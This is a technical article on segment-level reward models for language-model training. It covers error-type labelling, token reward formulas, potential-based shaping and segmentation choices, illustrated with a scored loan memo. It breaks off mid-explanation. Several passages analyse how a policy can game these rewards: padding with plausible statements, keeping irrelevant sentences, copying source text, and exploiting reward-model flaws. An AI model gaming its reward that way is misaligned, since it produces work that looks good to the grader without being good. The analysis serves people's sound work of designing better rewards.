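# Segment-level reward models trained on error-type labels for grading long model outputs

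## What segment-level error labels and reward models are

A segment-level reward model is a machine-learning model that scores each part of a text written by a language model, such as a sentence, for a named kind of error, such as a false or irrelevant statement. Developers use the scores to train the language model that wrote the text. More commonly, they give the whole text one score. That works reasonably well for a short answer, but a long document can be mostly right and badly wrong in one place, and a single score does not show where. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) proposed the segment-level method in roughly its present form in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. By then, researchers who evaluate machine translation had been marking errors in a similar way for about a decade.

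### Training a language model from feedback

After its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it receives, which is different from doing what a user asks. The standard remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Human labellers first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The labellers then ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a second model, called the reward model, to predict the rankings. Finally, the language model wrote new answers, the reward model gave each one a numerical score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring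 answers more probable.

The policy is the language model being trained. A grader is anything that scores the policy's output, whether a person, a reward model, or another language model prompted to give a verdict.

Turning rankings into numbers takes one assumption. If *r* is the reward model's score, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

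P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit people's choices. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding the same constant to every score does not change these probabilities, so a score of 0.8 means little on its own. It only ranks an answer against others to the same prompt. Lambert sums up the question behind such a model as "How good is this whole answer?", and this kind of score is a holistic reward.

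### An example: a loan memo

Suppose a bank gives a language model a borrower's accounts and loan agreement and asks for a short memo on the borrower. The model writes six sentences.

| | Sentence in the memo | Facts in the bank's documents | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | "Revenue rose 12%, from $50m to $56m." | The same | No error |
| S2 | "Net debt fell to $18m." | Net debt is $28m | Factual error |
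| S3 | Praise for the location of the borrower's office | No bearing on the loan | Irrelevance |
| S4 | "Net debt is therefore 1.5 times EBITDA of $12m." | 2.33 times | Factual error, inherited from S2 |
| S5 | "The covenant limit is 2.0 times." | The same | No error |
| S6 | "The borrower complies." | The borrower is over the limit | Factual error, inherited from S2 through S4 |

EBITDA (earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation) is a rough measure of the cash a business generates. A covenant is a condition in the loan agreement, which here requires that net debt not exceed twice EBITDA. A breach often lets the lender demand repayment or reopen the terms. The memo also leaves out that the loan matures in three months. This error is an omission, meaning that content is missing, so there is no sentence in the memo to attach it to.

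S4 and S6 are inherited errors. Eighteen divided by twelve is 1.5, and 1.5 is below 2.0, so the reasoning is sound and only the starting figure is false. The bank would act on S6, so its severity (how much the error matters) is higher than that of S2, where the mistake began, and far higher than that of S3.

### What a single score leaves out

Suppose a reviewer prefers another memo that has the right net debt but a slightly clumsier style. The reward model's training data record the preference but not the reason for it. Later, when the policy writes a memo like the one above, the reward model gives the whole memo one low score. In the usual set-up, as Wu and colleagues describe it, the last token (a word or piece of a word) gets that score and every earlier token gets zero. Training on this score makes the policy less likely to write the correct S1 and S5 as well as the false S2.

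The policy can still learn from this. Over thousands of memos, accurate revenue figures appear in good and bad memos alike, so their effects on training roughly cancel, while misread debt figures appear mostly in bad memos and so become less likely. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm in both papers, also trains a value model that estimates at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO can use these estimates to assign some of the penalty to the tokens where expected reward fell, but the value model is also trained only on whole-text totals.

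Credit assignment is the problem of working out which part of an output earned the reward. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) argue in *Let's Verify Step by Step* that it gets worse on hard problems, because most outputs contain an error somewhere and learning that one more does adds little information. Length should have the same effect. If each sentence had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, a ten-sentence answer would contain an error about 18% of the time and a 200-sentence report about 98% of the time, so labeling the report "faulty" would add almost no information. Comparing two faulty reports provides more information, but only about which one is better.

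People also find such comparisons hard. Reasonable reviewers will disagree about whether a memo with the wrong debt figure is better than one with the right figures but no maturity date, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators struggled to compare texts that mix several kinds of fault. Their reward model for overall preference picked the better answer of a pair 57.2% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A model that compared answers only for completeness was right 70.9% of the time. The gap probably overstates the benefit of a narrower question, because the completeness pairs came from an automatic count of the source sentences each answer covered, which is likely to be more consistent than human choices.

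### The method in four steps

1. **Cut the output into segments.** A segment is a unit that a fixed rule produces, for instance every sentence. Wu and colleagues used a different size for each group of errors: whole sentences for factual errors, the pieces between commas and semicolons for irrelevance, repetition and incoherence, and the entire answer for missing information.

2. **Label each segment with an error type.** Human annotators usually mark spans, which are stretches of text that can start and end at any word, and a rule then carries the marks over to segments. For Wu and colleagues, a segment counts as faulty if a marked span overlaps it. Their annotators had the question, some Wikipedia passages and a machine-written answer. They highlighted each fault as tightly as they could and chose its type. Where one span had several faults, a fixed order settled the matter, with irrelevance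 ahead of falsehood, so a false claim about the borrower's office would count as irrelevant and nothing else. For an omission, annotators pointed to the passage sentence that the answer should have used. An AI labeller, which is a language model that marks errors in place of a person, can take over this step.

3. **Train a reward model on the labels.** Wu and colleagues trained one for each group of errors. The factual model takes the question, the passages and the answer as input, with a separator before each sentence, and its output at each separator is "has error" or "no error". The relevance model does without the passages. The memo shows why that is reasonable: no grader could fault S2 without the accounts, whereas S3 is plainly off the point to anyone who knows what the bank asked for. Missing information has no segment, so its reward model learned from comparisons between whole answers,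 and that part of the scheme stayed holistic.

4. **Train the policy against the reward models.** The policy writes new outputs, the reward models score them, and each score goes to the last token of the segment that it concerns. Scores at many points within one output are called a dense reward. The reinforcement learning algorithm is the same as before, apart from a formula that weights and adds up the scores.

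Applied to the memo, the method would reward S1 and S5 and penalise S2 and S3 for their separate errors. Wu and colleagues instruct annotators to check whether a statement agrees with the sources, and by that test S4 and S6 are as false as S2. The policy would therefore receive three equal penalties for one misread figure, and nothing would mark S6 as the most important error. Wu and colleagues' scheme separates major from minor cases of missing background information, but it has no severity levels for false statements and no label for errors inherited from earlier statements. Anyone training on professional documents has to add both or do without them.

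Wu and colleagues acknowledge that each new task needs its own error types and segment sizes, worked out by hand, and that using several reward models takes more compute than using one. They also maintain that error labels cost no more than preferences, since annotators spent about six minutes per question on either. That is true per question, but in six minutes an annotator either labeled the errors in one answer or made six pairwise comparisons among four answers, so preference data covers more model-written text for the same money.

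### From translation error marking to rewards

People who judge translations moved from scores to errors well before anyone trained a language model this way. The main yearly competition in machine translation, WMT, used five-point ratings of adequacy and fluency in 2006, then rankings, then a continuous scale. All of these ask the rater for an overall verdict. Two European Union projects that ran between 2012 and 2018 produced an alternative, the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), under which a rater marks each error, classifies it and gives it a severity; a formula then computes the score from the marks. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, put the case for it simply: any score for a translation already rests on noticing its errors, so raters may as well write the errors down. (In this literature a "segment" is a unit of the source text together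 with its translation, usually about a sentence.)

Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in three human and seven machine translations of the same English news texts into German. WMT's own ratings had ranked one of the human translations last, but error marking ranked it third, behind the other two human translations. Some of that change came from using better raters, since professionals who only scored each segment from 0 to 6 also ranked the three human translations highest. But error marking showed a wider gap between the human and machine translations, and it recorded what was wrong with each one.

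Two lines of work in 2023 automated this kind of labelling. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023), in *The Devil is in the Errors*, prompted large language models to list the errors in a translation with a category and severity for each, and computed the score from the list. They argued that a single low score doesn't show a user which part of the translation to fix. They used the labels only to evaluate translations, not to change the system that had produced them. Wu and colleagues fed located, typed errors back into training. They tested this on making text less toxic and on answering questions in a paragraph of around 100 words, using policies that were small even for the time, and reported fewer errors than with holistic RLHF.

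### Reasoning steps and rubrics

People confuse step-by-step grading of mathematical reasoning with segment-level labelling because the two are similar. Lightman and colleagues had annotators label the steps of machine-written solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The labels don't record the type of error, and they stop at the first wrong step. That is sensible for mathematics, where finding the first mistake is enough to show that a solution is wrong. In the loan memo, labelling would stop at S2 and miss the irrelevance in S3, the correct covenant limit in S5, and the false verdict in S6 that could cost the bank money.

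The scores also combine differently. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, so one bad step gives the whole solution a low score. That suits a proof, which fails if any step is wrong, but a memo can still be good despite a pointless remark about an office. They also used the reward model only to choose the best of many finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. Developers who do train against step-level scores run a risk that *VeriGate* (2026) describes. Because the reward model is trained on imperfect labels, a policy can learn to exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes a similar objection to learned judges of steps and replaces them with checks run by a program.

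Segment-level reward models are also learned judges, so the objection applies to them. Program checks would help with only part of the memo. A program can confirm the percentage in S1, but it would also pass the division in S4 unless it looked up net debt in the accounts. It also has no obvious way to recognise that S3 is irrelevant.

A rubric, by contrast, is a list of written criteria, often specific to one prompt, and a grader usually checks the whole output against it. Lambert describes reinforcement learning on such checks as an established way to improve skills like scientific reasoning. A rubric for the memo could include "states when the loan matures", which would catch the omission. It could also include "all figures match the accounts". The memo would fail that item, but the failure wouldn't show that the problem started in S2.

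## How error labels become a reward

The labels on the loan memo are words attached to sentences, but a reinforcement learning algorithm needs a number at every token. To produce these numbers, Wu and colleagues train reward models to predict the labels, then add up the predictions with a weight for each group of errors. On the memo, this weighted sum gives the policy more reward for keeping the pointless remark about the borrower's office than for deleting it.

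### From marked spans to scores

All three reward models start from Longformer-base, a small language model built to read long inputs. Wu and colleagues train the factual model to predict the label "has error" or "no error" at the separator before each sentence. If the model gives the human label a probability *p*, the training loss for that sentence is −log *p*. The loss is 0.05 when the model is confident and correct (*p* = 0.95) and 3.0 when it is confident and wrong (*p* = 0.05).

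Under the overlap rule, one wrong figure makes a whole sentence faulty, and a span that crosses a full stop makes both sentences faulty. However, Wu and colleagues dropped irrelevance spans shorter than five words, most of which carried little information or came from over-strict annotators. They also left sentences marked only as irrelevant out of the factual model's training data, because annotators had not checked whether irrelevant text was true. This left the factual model with 1,600 faulty and 3,411 clean sentences.

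During policy training, each prediction becomes +1 for "no error" or −1 for "has error". This discards the model's confidence, so a sentence that is 51% likely to be error-free gets the same reward as one that is 99% likely. On development data, the factual model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly and the relevance model classified 69.6% of sentence pieces correctly, so many of the rewards have the wrong sign.

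The completeness model, which learns from comparisons between whole answers, has a different loss:

loss = −log σ(R(more complete answer) − R(less complete answer))

where σ is the curve that turned score gaps into preference probabilities in holistic RLHF. As there, a single score, such as a completeness score of −0.5, has no meaning on its own.

### The reward at each token

Wu and colleagues combine the scores into one reward *r* for the token at position *t*:

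r_t = Σ_k Σ_j 1[t = T_jk] · w_k · R_k(x, y, j) − β · log( P_policy(a_t | s_t) / P_start(a_t | s_t) )

In the first term, *k* runs over the error types and *j* over the segments for that type. T_jk is the position of the last token in segment *j*, and the bracket equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. R_k(x, y, j) is the score of segment *j* in output *y* to prompt *x*, and w_k is the weight of the error type. A token in the middle of a sentence therefore gets nothing from this term, while a token that ends both a sentence and a clause gets both a factual score and a relevance score.

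The weights were 0.5 for facts, 0.3 for relevance and 0.3 for completeness. Wu and colleagues fixed the factual weight and searched for values of the other two that let all three rewards rise during training. The weights may therefore not match how much each type of error matters to a reader.

The second term penalizes the policy at every token for moving away from the starting model. Here a_t is the token and s_t is the text before it. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the starting model gave it, the logarithm is 0.69. At β = 0.3, the value Wu and colleagues used for question answering, the penalty for that token is 0.21. The penalty keeps the policy from producing odd text that happens to score well.

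### How credit reaches earlier tokens

The false figure in S2 is "$18m", but the score arrives only at the end of the sentence. PPO passes the credit back by calculating an advantage for each token, which measures how much better or worse things went from that token onwards than expected. PPO then makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less so. With V(s) as the value model's estimate of the reward still to come after text *s*:

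δ_t = r_t + γ·V(s_t+1) − V(s_t)

A_t = δ_t + (γλ)·δ_t+1 + (γλ)²·δ_t+2 + …

Each δ measures surprise as the reward received plus the change in the value model's prediction. A discount factor γ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, while setting γ to 1 keeps the arithmetic simple. The factor λ controls how far back each δ affects earlier steps.

Suppose the value model predicts 1.5 more reward just before the policy writes "$18m", and only 0.5 just after, because the figure contradicts the accounts. Then δ is −1.0 at the false figure, even though no reward has arrived yet. The value model's prediction already accounts for the penalty at the end of the sentence, so δ is small there.

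If the value model fails to predict the penalty at the last token of S2, λ spreads that penalty back over earlier tokens. Wu and colleagues found that λ = 0.95 worked best for segment rewards and 0.99 for holistic ones. At 0.95, a token ten places earlier gets 60% of the penalty and a token 50 places earlier gets 8%. The penalty also spreads across sentence boundaries. If S2 is eight tokens long, the last token of S1, which is correct, gets about two-thirds of the penalty for S2.

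The value model also determines which segment is penalized most for inherited errors. After reading S2, a good value model would already predict the penalties at S4 and S6, so most of the penalty for all three errors would fall on S2, where the figure was misread. With a poor value model, S6 is too far away for much of its penalty to reach S2, and the policy learns mainly to avoid the conclusion in S6. Limited memory forced Wu and colleagues to use a value model smaller than the policy, which makes the first outcome less likely.

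### Turning severity into numbers

Every false sentence scores −1 in this scheme, whether it misstates a date or says that a borrower in breach is compliant. Translation researchers weight errors by severity. *Learning from Others' Mistakes* (Zhang, Dadkhahi et al., 2024) gives the MQM weights that WMT uses: 25 for a passage that fails to translate the source at all, 5 for a major error, 1 for a minor error and 0.1 for a minor punctuation error. A translation's score is the sum of the weights of its marked spans, so one major error counts as much as 50 minor punctuation errors.

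WMT designed these weights to compare translations, and they may not suit training. Zhang and colleagues cut the top weight from 25 to 5 when they trained a model on the annotations. Ramos, Almeida and colleagues (2024) compared several scales in *Fine-Grained Reward Optimization for Machine Translation using Error Severity Mappings*. They used xCOMET, a model that marks error spans in translations and grades their severity, and gave every token the reward for the severity of its span. The policy was a 1.3-billion-parameter English-to-French translation model. COMET-22, in the last column, is an automatic measure of translation quality, and higher scores are better.

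| Scale | Correct | Minor | Major | Critical | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | – | – | – | – | 86.01 |
| Binary | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 85.87 |
| MQM | 0 | −1 | −5 | −25 | 85.97 |
| MQM reversed | 25 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 82.20 |
| Ramos and colleagues' own | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 87.17 |
| Their own, reversed | −1 | −2 | −4 | −8 | 85.90 |

The MQM weights brought no gain over ordinary fine-tuning. Ramos and colleagues attribute their own scale's success to its gradual steps, since sudden jumps in reward can make training unstable. But their scale also gives every token a positive reward, even one inside a critical error. In translation, the source text limits how long an output can reasonably be, and they add that PPO's limit on the size of each update helps prevent long outputs from accumulating too much reward. A memo has no source text to limit its length, and on this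 scale ten more tokens of any kind would add between 10 and 80 to its total reward.

Token rewards also make the penalty depend on an error's length as well as its severity. On the MQM scale, a major error of 21 tokens gets a penalty of 105, while a critical error of four tokens gets 100. A developer who wants a short critical error like "The borrower complies" (S6) to dominate the memo's score should therefore apply the penalty once per error. The memo then scores −36, with S3 labeled minor, S2 and S4 major, and S6 critical, and S6 accounts for 25 of the 36 penalty points.

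### The loan memo, scored

We now apply Wu and colleagues' formula and weights. To keep the calculation short, we score both relevance and facts by whole sentences, assume that the reward models make no mistakes, and ignore the penalty for moving away from the starting model. We set the completeness score to −0.5 because the maturity date is missing.

| Sentence | Facts (× 0.5) | Relevance (× 0.3) | Net |
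|---|---|---|---|
| S1, revenue | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| S2, net debt | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| S3, office | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| S4, debt ratio | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| S5, covenant limit | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| S6, "complies" | −0.5 | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| Completeness (−0.5 × 0.3) | | | −0.15 |
| **Total** | | | **1.05** |

A memo with a false conclusion gets a positive reward. Any editor would delete segment S3, but deleting it lowers the total reward to 0.85, because S3 gets 0.5 for containing nothing false and loses only 0.3 for being irrelevant.

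This result would change if the factual model classified S3 as false, which is possible because the model had no training labels for sentences that were only irrelevant. S3 would then score −0.8. Wu and colleagues also score relevance separately for each piece of a sentence between commas or semicolons. If S3 had one comma, it would lose 0.6 for irrelevance and score −0.1 overall. Each extra comma in a relevant sentence would add 0.3.

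More generally, the policy can raise its expected reward by adding any statement on the topic that is more than 20% likely to be true, because a relevant sentence with probability *p* of being true has an expected reward of 0.8*p* − 0.2(1 − *p*), or *p* − 0.2. A score of +1 or −1 is the same as a score of 0 or −1, doubled, with 1 added. Adding 1 to every segment's score would be harmless if all outputs had the same number of segments, but when the policy chooses the number, the added 1 rewards it for writing more of them. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that in reinforcement learning generally, bonuses repeated at each step can favour longer sequences of actions and delay the end of a task.

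Wu and colleagues' experiments show some sign of this. When they removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer and the policy copied large amounts of text from the source passages. Copied text is nearly always true to its source, so copying was an easy way to earn the factual reward. But the completeness model also rewards copying, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two caused the growth. With all three reward models, answers grew by only about 5%. The penalty for drifting from the starting model may have helped limit the growth, and a limit of 200 tokens left little room for padding.

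### Averaging and penalties

One possible fix is to average the scores for each error type instead of adding them. The memo then scores 0.05 with or without S3, but only because S3's score of 0.2 happens to equal the average for the sentences. An extra sentence raises the memo's score if it scores above the average of the others. If S2, S4 and S6 were correct, the other sentences would average 0.8, and deleting S3 would raise the score. In a memo whose other sentences averaged below 0.2, keeping S3 would still raise it.

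Averaging also favours short, safe outputs. A memo containing only S1 averages 0.8 and would score worse than the full memo only if its completeness score fell below −2.5. In a long report, averaging reduces the effect of each correction on the reward. Fixing one false sentence out of 200 raises the reward by 0.005.

Another option is to score only the errors, with 0 for a clean segment and −1 for a faulty one. The memo then gets −1.95, and deleting S3 raises it to −1.65, as it should. But deleting any doubtful sentence also raises the reward, and a blank page has no faulty sentences, so only the completeness score counts against it. At a weight of 0.3, that score would have to be below −6.5 for the blank page to score worse than this memo. Penalty-only scoring therefore depends heavily on the completeness score, which is the only part of the scheme that cannot locate errors.

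A more targeted fix would be to withhold the factual score from any sentence that the relevance model flags, because under their instructions, annotators didn't check irrelevant text for truth. S3 would then score −0.3, and deleting it would raise the total from 0.55 to 0.85. The policy would still gain from relevant guesses, but severity weights can discourage these, because they determine how probable a claim must be for adding it to raise the expected reward. If a false sentence scored −5 instead of −1, as a major error would under MQM, a relevant sentence would have to be more than 73% likely to be true.

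### When a dense reward leaves the best policy unchanged

So far the segment scores have been the goal. A developer who trusts a score for the whole document might instead want segment scores only to speed up learning. In that case, the added rewards should not change which policy is best. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows when this condition holds.

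Their method, potential-based shaping, starts from a function Φ that assigns a number to every state. In text generation, a state is the prompt plus everything written so far. The added reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

With γ = 1, the sum over a whole output telescopes because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, leaving only Φ(end) − Φ(start). Φ(start) is the same for every answer to a prompt. If Φ is zero at the end of every output, all answers to that prompt receive the same extra total, so their ranking cannot change. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses this last condition for tasks that end after a finite number of steps.

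According to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, any added reward not of this form may make a worse policy optimal unless the developer knows more about the task. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known failures in reward design to such rewards. Their proof covers ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the best policy always takes the best action. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) extends it to policies that choose each token with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, which is closer to how language models work. Shaping lowers the value of every possible next token by the same amount, Φ(s), so their relative probabilities stay the same.

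Wu and colleagues' rewards for question answering do not have this form, because they are never subtracted at the end. A developer could convert them by letting Φ be the running total of segment scores and resetting it to zero at the last token. S3 would then add 0.2 to the reward when the policy wrote it, and the reset would subtract that 0.2 at the last token. The best memo would depend only on the trusted whole-document score, and the segment scores would affect only how fast the policy learned. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy, though. With λ = 0.95, the deduction at the end of a long report would have little effect on the credit given to early sentences, except through the value model.

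Wu and colleagues' toxicity reward does telescope. They used Perspective, a classifier that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and rewarded each sentence by the toxicity of the text before it minus the toxicity of the text including it. If an empty text scores 0 and the scores after three sentences are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5, the rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, the negative of the final toxicity. The holistic version gives 1 minus the final toxicity, which differs only by a constant. Φ does not return to zero here, nor should it, because the final toxicity is what training aims to reduce. The formula only divides that toxicity among the sentences, so extra harmless sentences earn nothing.

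The toxicity experiment therefore largely isolates the effect of reward density. The dense version reached lower toxicity in fewer steps, but it also used a smaller penalty for diverging from the starting model (β of 0.1 against 0.3), which let the policy change more freely.

*Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) instead divides the total using Shapley values, a method from game theory that credits each unit with its average contribution across all the orders in which the units could be added. The shares always add up to the holistic reward. The drawback is the computation required, since an exact calculation for six sentences needs scores for 64 combinations of them.

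The choice of Φ also affects which errors get a signal. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) describes an ideal potential for proofs based on the chance of success. It rises through correct steps, collapses at the first error, and gives no signal afterwards. Like labelling that stops at the first wrong step, this potential would give no signal for anything in the memo after S2.

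A developer may also want to improve Φ while the policy trains. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* relies on an earlier proof that this is safe. *Length Value Model* (2026), which discusses shaping with a predictor of remaining length, instead recommends keeping the potential fixed, because the standard guarantee doesn't directly cover a potential that changes along with the policy. The shaping terms cancel only if the number subtracted on leaving a state equals the number added on entering it. Updating Φ between outputs preserves this equality, but changing it arbitrarily in the middle of an output can break it.

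### Reward models that predict the final score

Score differences work only if the grader gives sensible scores to unfinished text. Standard reward models don't, because their training uses only the score at the last token. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, tested this by having reward models pick the better of two answers after reading only the first half of each. Standard models built on Qwen3 and Llama were right 48% to 60% of the time, compared with 84% to 94% on complete answers.

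Nikulkov's remedy, temporally coherent reward modelling, trains the score at every token to equal the expected final score given the text so far. It adds two terms to the usual preference loss, which penalise the squared gap between each intermediate score and the final score, and between neighbouring scores. Both terms treat the later score as a fixed target, so training pulls the early scores towards the final one without distorting it. The terms match the two standard ways of training a value model, which are to predict the eventual return and to predict the model's own estimate at the next step.

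Accuracy on half-answers rose from 60.1% to 88.9% with the largest model (32 billion parameters), but only from 52.3% to 57.6% with the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on complete answers stayed within 0.6 points of the standard model at every size. The method needs no new labels. One model can also act as both reward model and value model in PPO, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%.

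The change in score at each token shows how much that token altered the expected result, and the changes add up to the final score. In one example, the policy listed Fibonacci numbers and wrote 10 instead of 8. The score dropped sharply at the 10, then partly recovered as correct numbers followed. In the loan memo, the score should drop at "$18m", and the inherited errors in S4 and S6 should lower it only slightly more because the prediction would already account for them. That is sensible for training, but anyone using the drops to find the most dangerous sentence would miss S6.

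These changes in score don't identify the type of error. They are also estimates, and Nikulkov found that they deviate measurably from true expected values. ProcessBench tests whether a grader can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. An 8-billion-parameter version scored 44.9 out of 100 on average, while a 72-billion-parameter model trained on step labels scored 78.3. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from the difference in size, but the result gives no reason to expect that whole-answer preferences can replace error labels.

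### Credit for partial progress

Penalising errors can make a reward dense, and so can rewarding progress towards a known solution. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) begins with a bias in the simple version of rewarding progress. If a policy gets a point for each intermediate result in a reference solution, an attempt that collects many results but never reaches the answer can outscore a correct solution that takes a shorter route.

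Fu and colleagues' method counts how many of the reference's *n* points an attempt has reached and rewards each segment by the increase. Reaching a later point also gives full credit for the earlier points that led to it, so a correct final answer earns all *n* points by any route. The segment rewards add up to the final count, and only reaching the answer guarantees the maximum. Fu and colleagues prove that this reward has the same best policies as a reward for the final answer alone, provided that some policy can reach the answer practically every time.

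That condition may fail on hard tasks. Suppose a policy can either collect eight points out of ten for certain, or try an approach that gives the full answer 70% of the time and nothing otherwise. The safe option earns more under the point count, because the risky one averages only seven points, but the risky option earns more if only the full answer is rewarded. Failed attempts keep their points under this reward method, unlike under potential-based shaping, so that a policy that never succeeds still has something to learn from.

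Fu and colleagues tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model on synthetic mathematics problems of increasing length, with a Gemini model counting the points. On the longest problems, segment-level rewards produced a 19.1% success rate, compared with 8.9% when the same partial credit went to the whole attempt and 9.1% when only the final answer was rewarded. On the shortest problems, segment-level rewards produced 65.2%, compared with 75.8% for whole-attempt credit and 68.4% for the final answer alone. Assigning credit to specific segments therefore helped only on the longer problems.

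A memo has no final answer that makes the rest unnecessary, so a correct verdict on the covenant would not excuse a wrong debt figure. Counting still works for measuring completeness. A bank could list six required facts, including the maturity date, and reward each one once. This would cap the total, so repetition and remarks about the office would add nothing. The credit for each fact would go to the sentence that first supplied it. Errors outside the list would still need their own penalties.

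### Comparing the same segment across outputs

Many developers now use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which trains without a value model. The policy generates several outputs for one prompt, and each output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token in an output gets the same advantage, which brings back the credit assignment problem of holistic rewards.

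*SD-GRPO* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares outputs separately for each segment. Suppose four memos all state net debt in their second sentence and only one gets it right. With scores of +1 and −1, that sentence gets an advantage of +1.73 in the correct memo and −0.58 in each of the others, whatever else the memos contain. If all four were right, the advantage would be zero. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the advantages, so this method removes any fixed reward per segment, as long as the outputs have matching segments.

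Kim and colleagues also calculate how much credit ordinary GRPO misplaces. The average squared error is 2(1 − κ), where κ is the correlation between the advantage of the whole output and that of one segment. If the output's reward is the average of *S* independent and equally variable segments, κ is 1/√*S*. With four segments the squared error is 1, equal to the variance of the correct signal. With 100 segments it is 1.8, close to the value of 2 for an advantage uncorrelated with the segment's. The effect of this error on training also grows with segment length.

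The experiments used models with 2 to 8 billion parameters that describe images. When the segments were captions for three to seven unrelated pictures, the method improved similarity to human captions, measured by BERTScore, in every configuration. The gains with ordinary GRPO were 0.012 to 0.028. On questions about charts, accuracy rose by 1.0 to 3.2 points when the models reasoned before answering, and changes ranged from −1.7 to +1.9 points when they didn't. The chart test had only 272 questions, so one point is about three answers.

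Dividing by the standard deviation removes severity weights between segments, which matters for professional documents. If a developer multiplies all the scores for the memo's verdict by 25, the standard deviation also grows by a factor of 25, so the advantage stays the same. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Kim and colleagues also tested, leaves out the division and would preserve the weights.

Strict separation also fails when segments depend on each other. In the memo, S2 would get no penalty for the false verdict it causes in S6. Kim and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in scientific figures, whose captions share context. An equal mix of segment and whole-output advantages worked better there than either alone. A similar mix would penalize S2 for some of the error in S6, but it would penalize S1 and S5, which are correct, by the same amount. The method also needs every output to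 divide into the same parts in the same order. Kim and colleagues ensured this with numbered answers and labelled captions, but two analysts' memos on the same borrower may have no sentence in common.

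## Where a segment begins and ends

The reward formulas above apply to segments that have already been defined. A developer has to choose those segments, and the choice determines which correct words share a penalty with a wrong one. If the unit is a token, the penalty for the false "$18m" in S2 can fall on the figure alone. If the unit is a paragraph and the loan memo is a single paragraph, the same penalty falls on all six sentences.

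### The units in use

| Unit | Method of cutting | Errors it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | The model's own word pieces | A wrong figure or name, a missing "not" | Most tokens mean little alone |
| Part-sentence | Sentence splitter, then commas and semicolons | Irrelevance, repetition | Punctuation changes the number of segments |
| Sentence | Sentence splitter | False statements | One wrong word makes the whole sentence faulty |
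| Claim | A language model rewrites the text as short statements | One false statement among several in a sentence | Scores are hard to map back to tokens |
| Uncertainty segment | A cut wherever the next token is hard to predict | Faulty phrases | The cuts depend on the model |
| Paragraph | Line breaks or an outline | Poor structure, missing topics | Small errors lose their location |
| Free span | An annotator's marks | Any error with a location | Annotators choose different end points |

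Wu and colleagues chose sentences and part-sentences because their annotators seldom marked exactly the same span but agreed reasonably well on whether one of these units contained an error. They found sentence ends with the language-processing library spaCy. In a financial document, a simpler splitter that cuts at every full stop would also split numbers at the decimal point, turning S5 into "The covenant limit is 2" and "0 times".

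Using claims as segments helps when a sentence makes several statements. S1 makes three: revenue was $50m, it is now $56m, and the rise is 12%. If only the percentage were wrong, a sentence label would penalise all three statements, while a claim label would penalise only the percentage. But rewriting sentences as claims can introduce mistakes, and the scores must then be mapped back to the original tokens. For example, "The borrower complies" becomes "the borrower complies with its net debt covenant", and more than half of the words in that claim are not in S6.

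Tokens give the most exact location, but exactness can make training less stable. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) divided each answer's single preference score among its sentences, its tokens, or both. To set a sentence's share, they replaced it with alternatives and measured how the reward model's score changed. A small network then set the shares of the tokens within each sentence. With a 9-billion-parameter policy and aggressive training settings, dividing by tokens alone was more prone to early instability than dividing by sentences. Later in training, the token version earned more reward than the sentence version, and the combination earned the most. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the combination beat sentences alone by 54.5% to 35.4% and tokens alone by 48.6% to 41.6%.

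Chen and colleagues conclude that dividing a noisy score too finely amplifies the noise. Their conclusion may not apply to error labels, because an annotator who marks "$18m" gives information about those particular tokens, while nobody in their experiment had judged individual tokens.

### Cutting where the model is uncertain

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, looked for a unit between the token and the sentence. They start from the probabilities that a language model gives to every possible next token. In the middle of a phrase, one continuation usually dominates. At the start of a new idea, many are plausible. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread:

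H = −Σ_v p(v) · log p(v)

The sum covers every token *v* in the model's vocabulary. H is zero when one token is certain and, with natural logarithms, about 1.79 when six tokens are equally likely. The method then works as follows:

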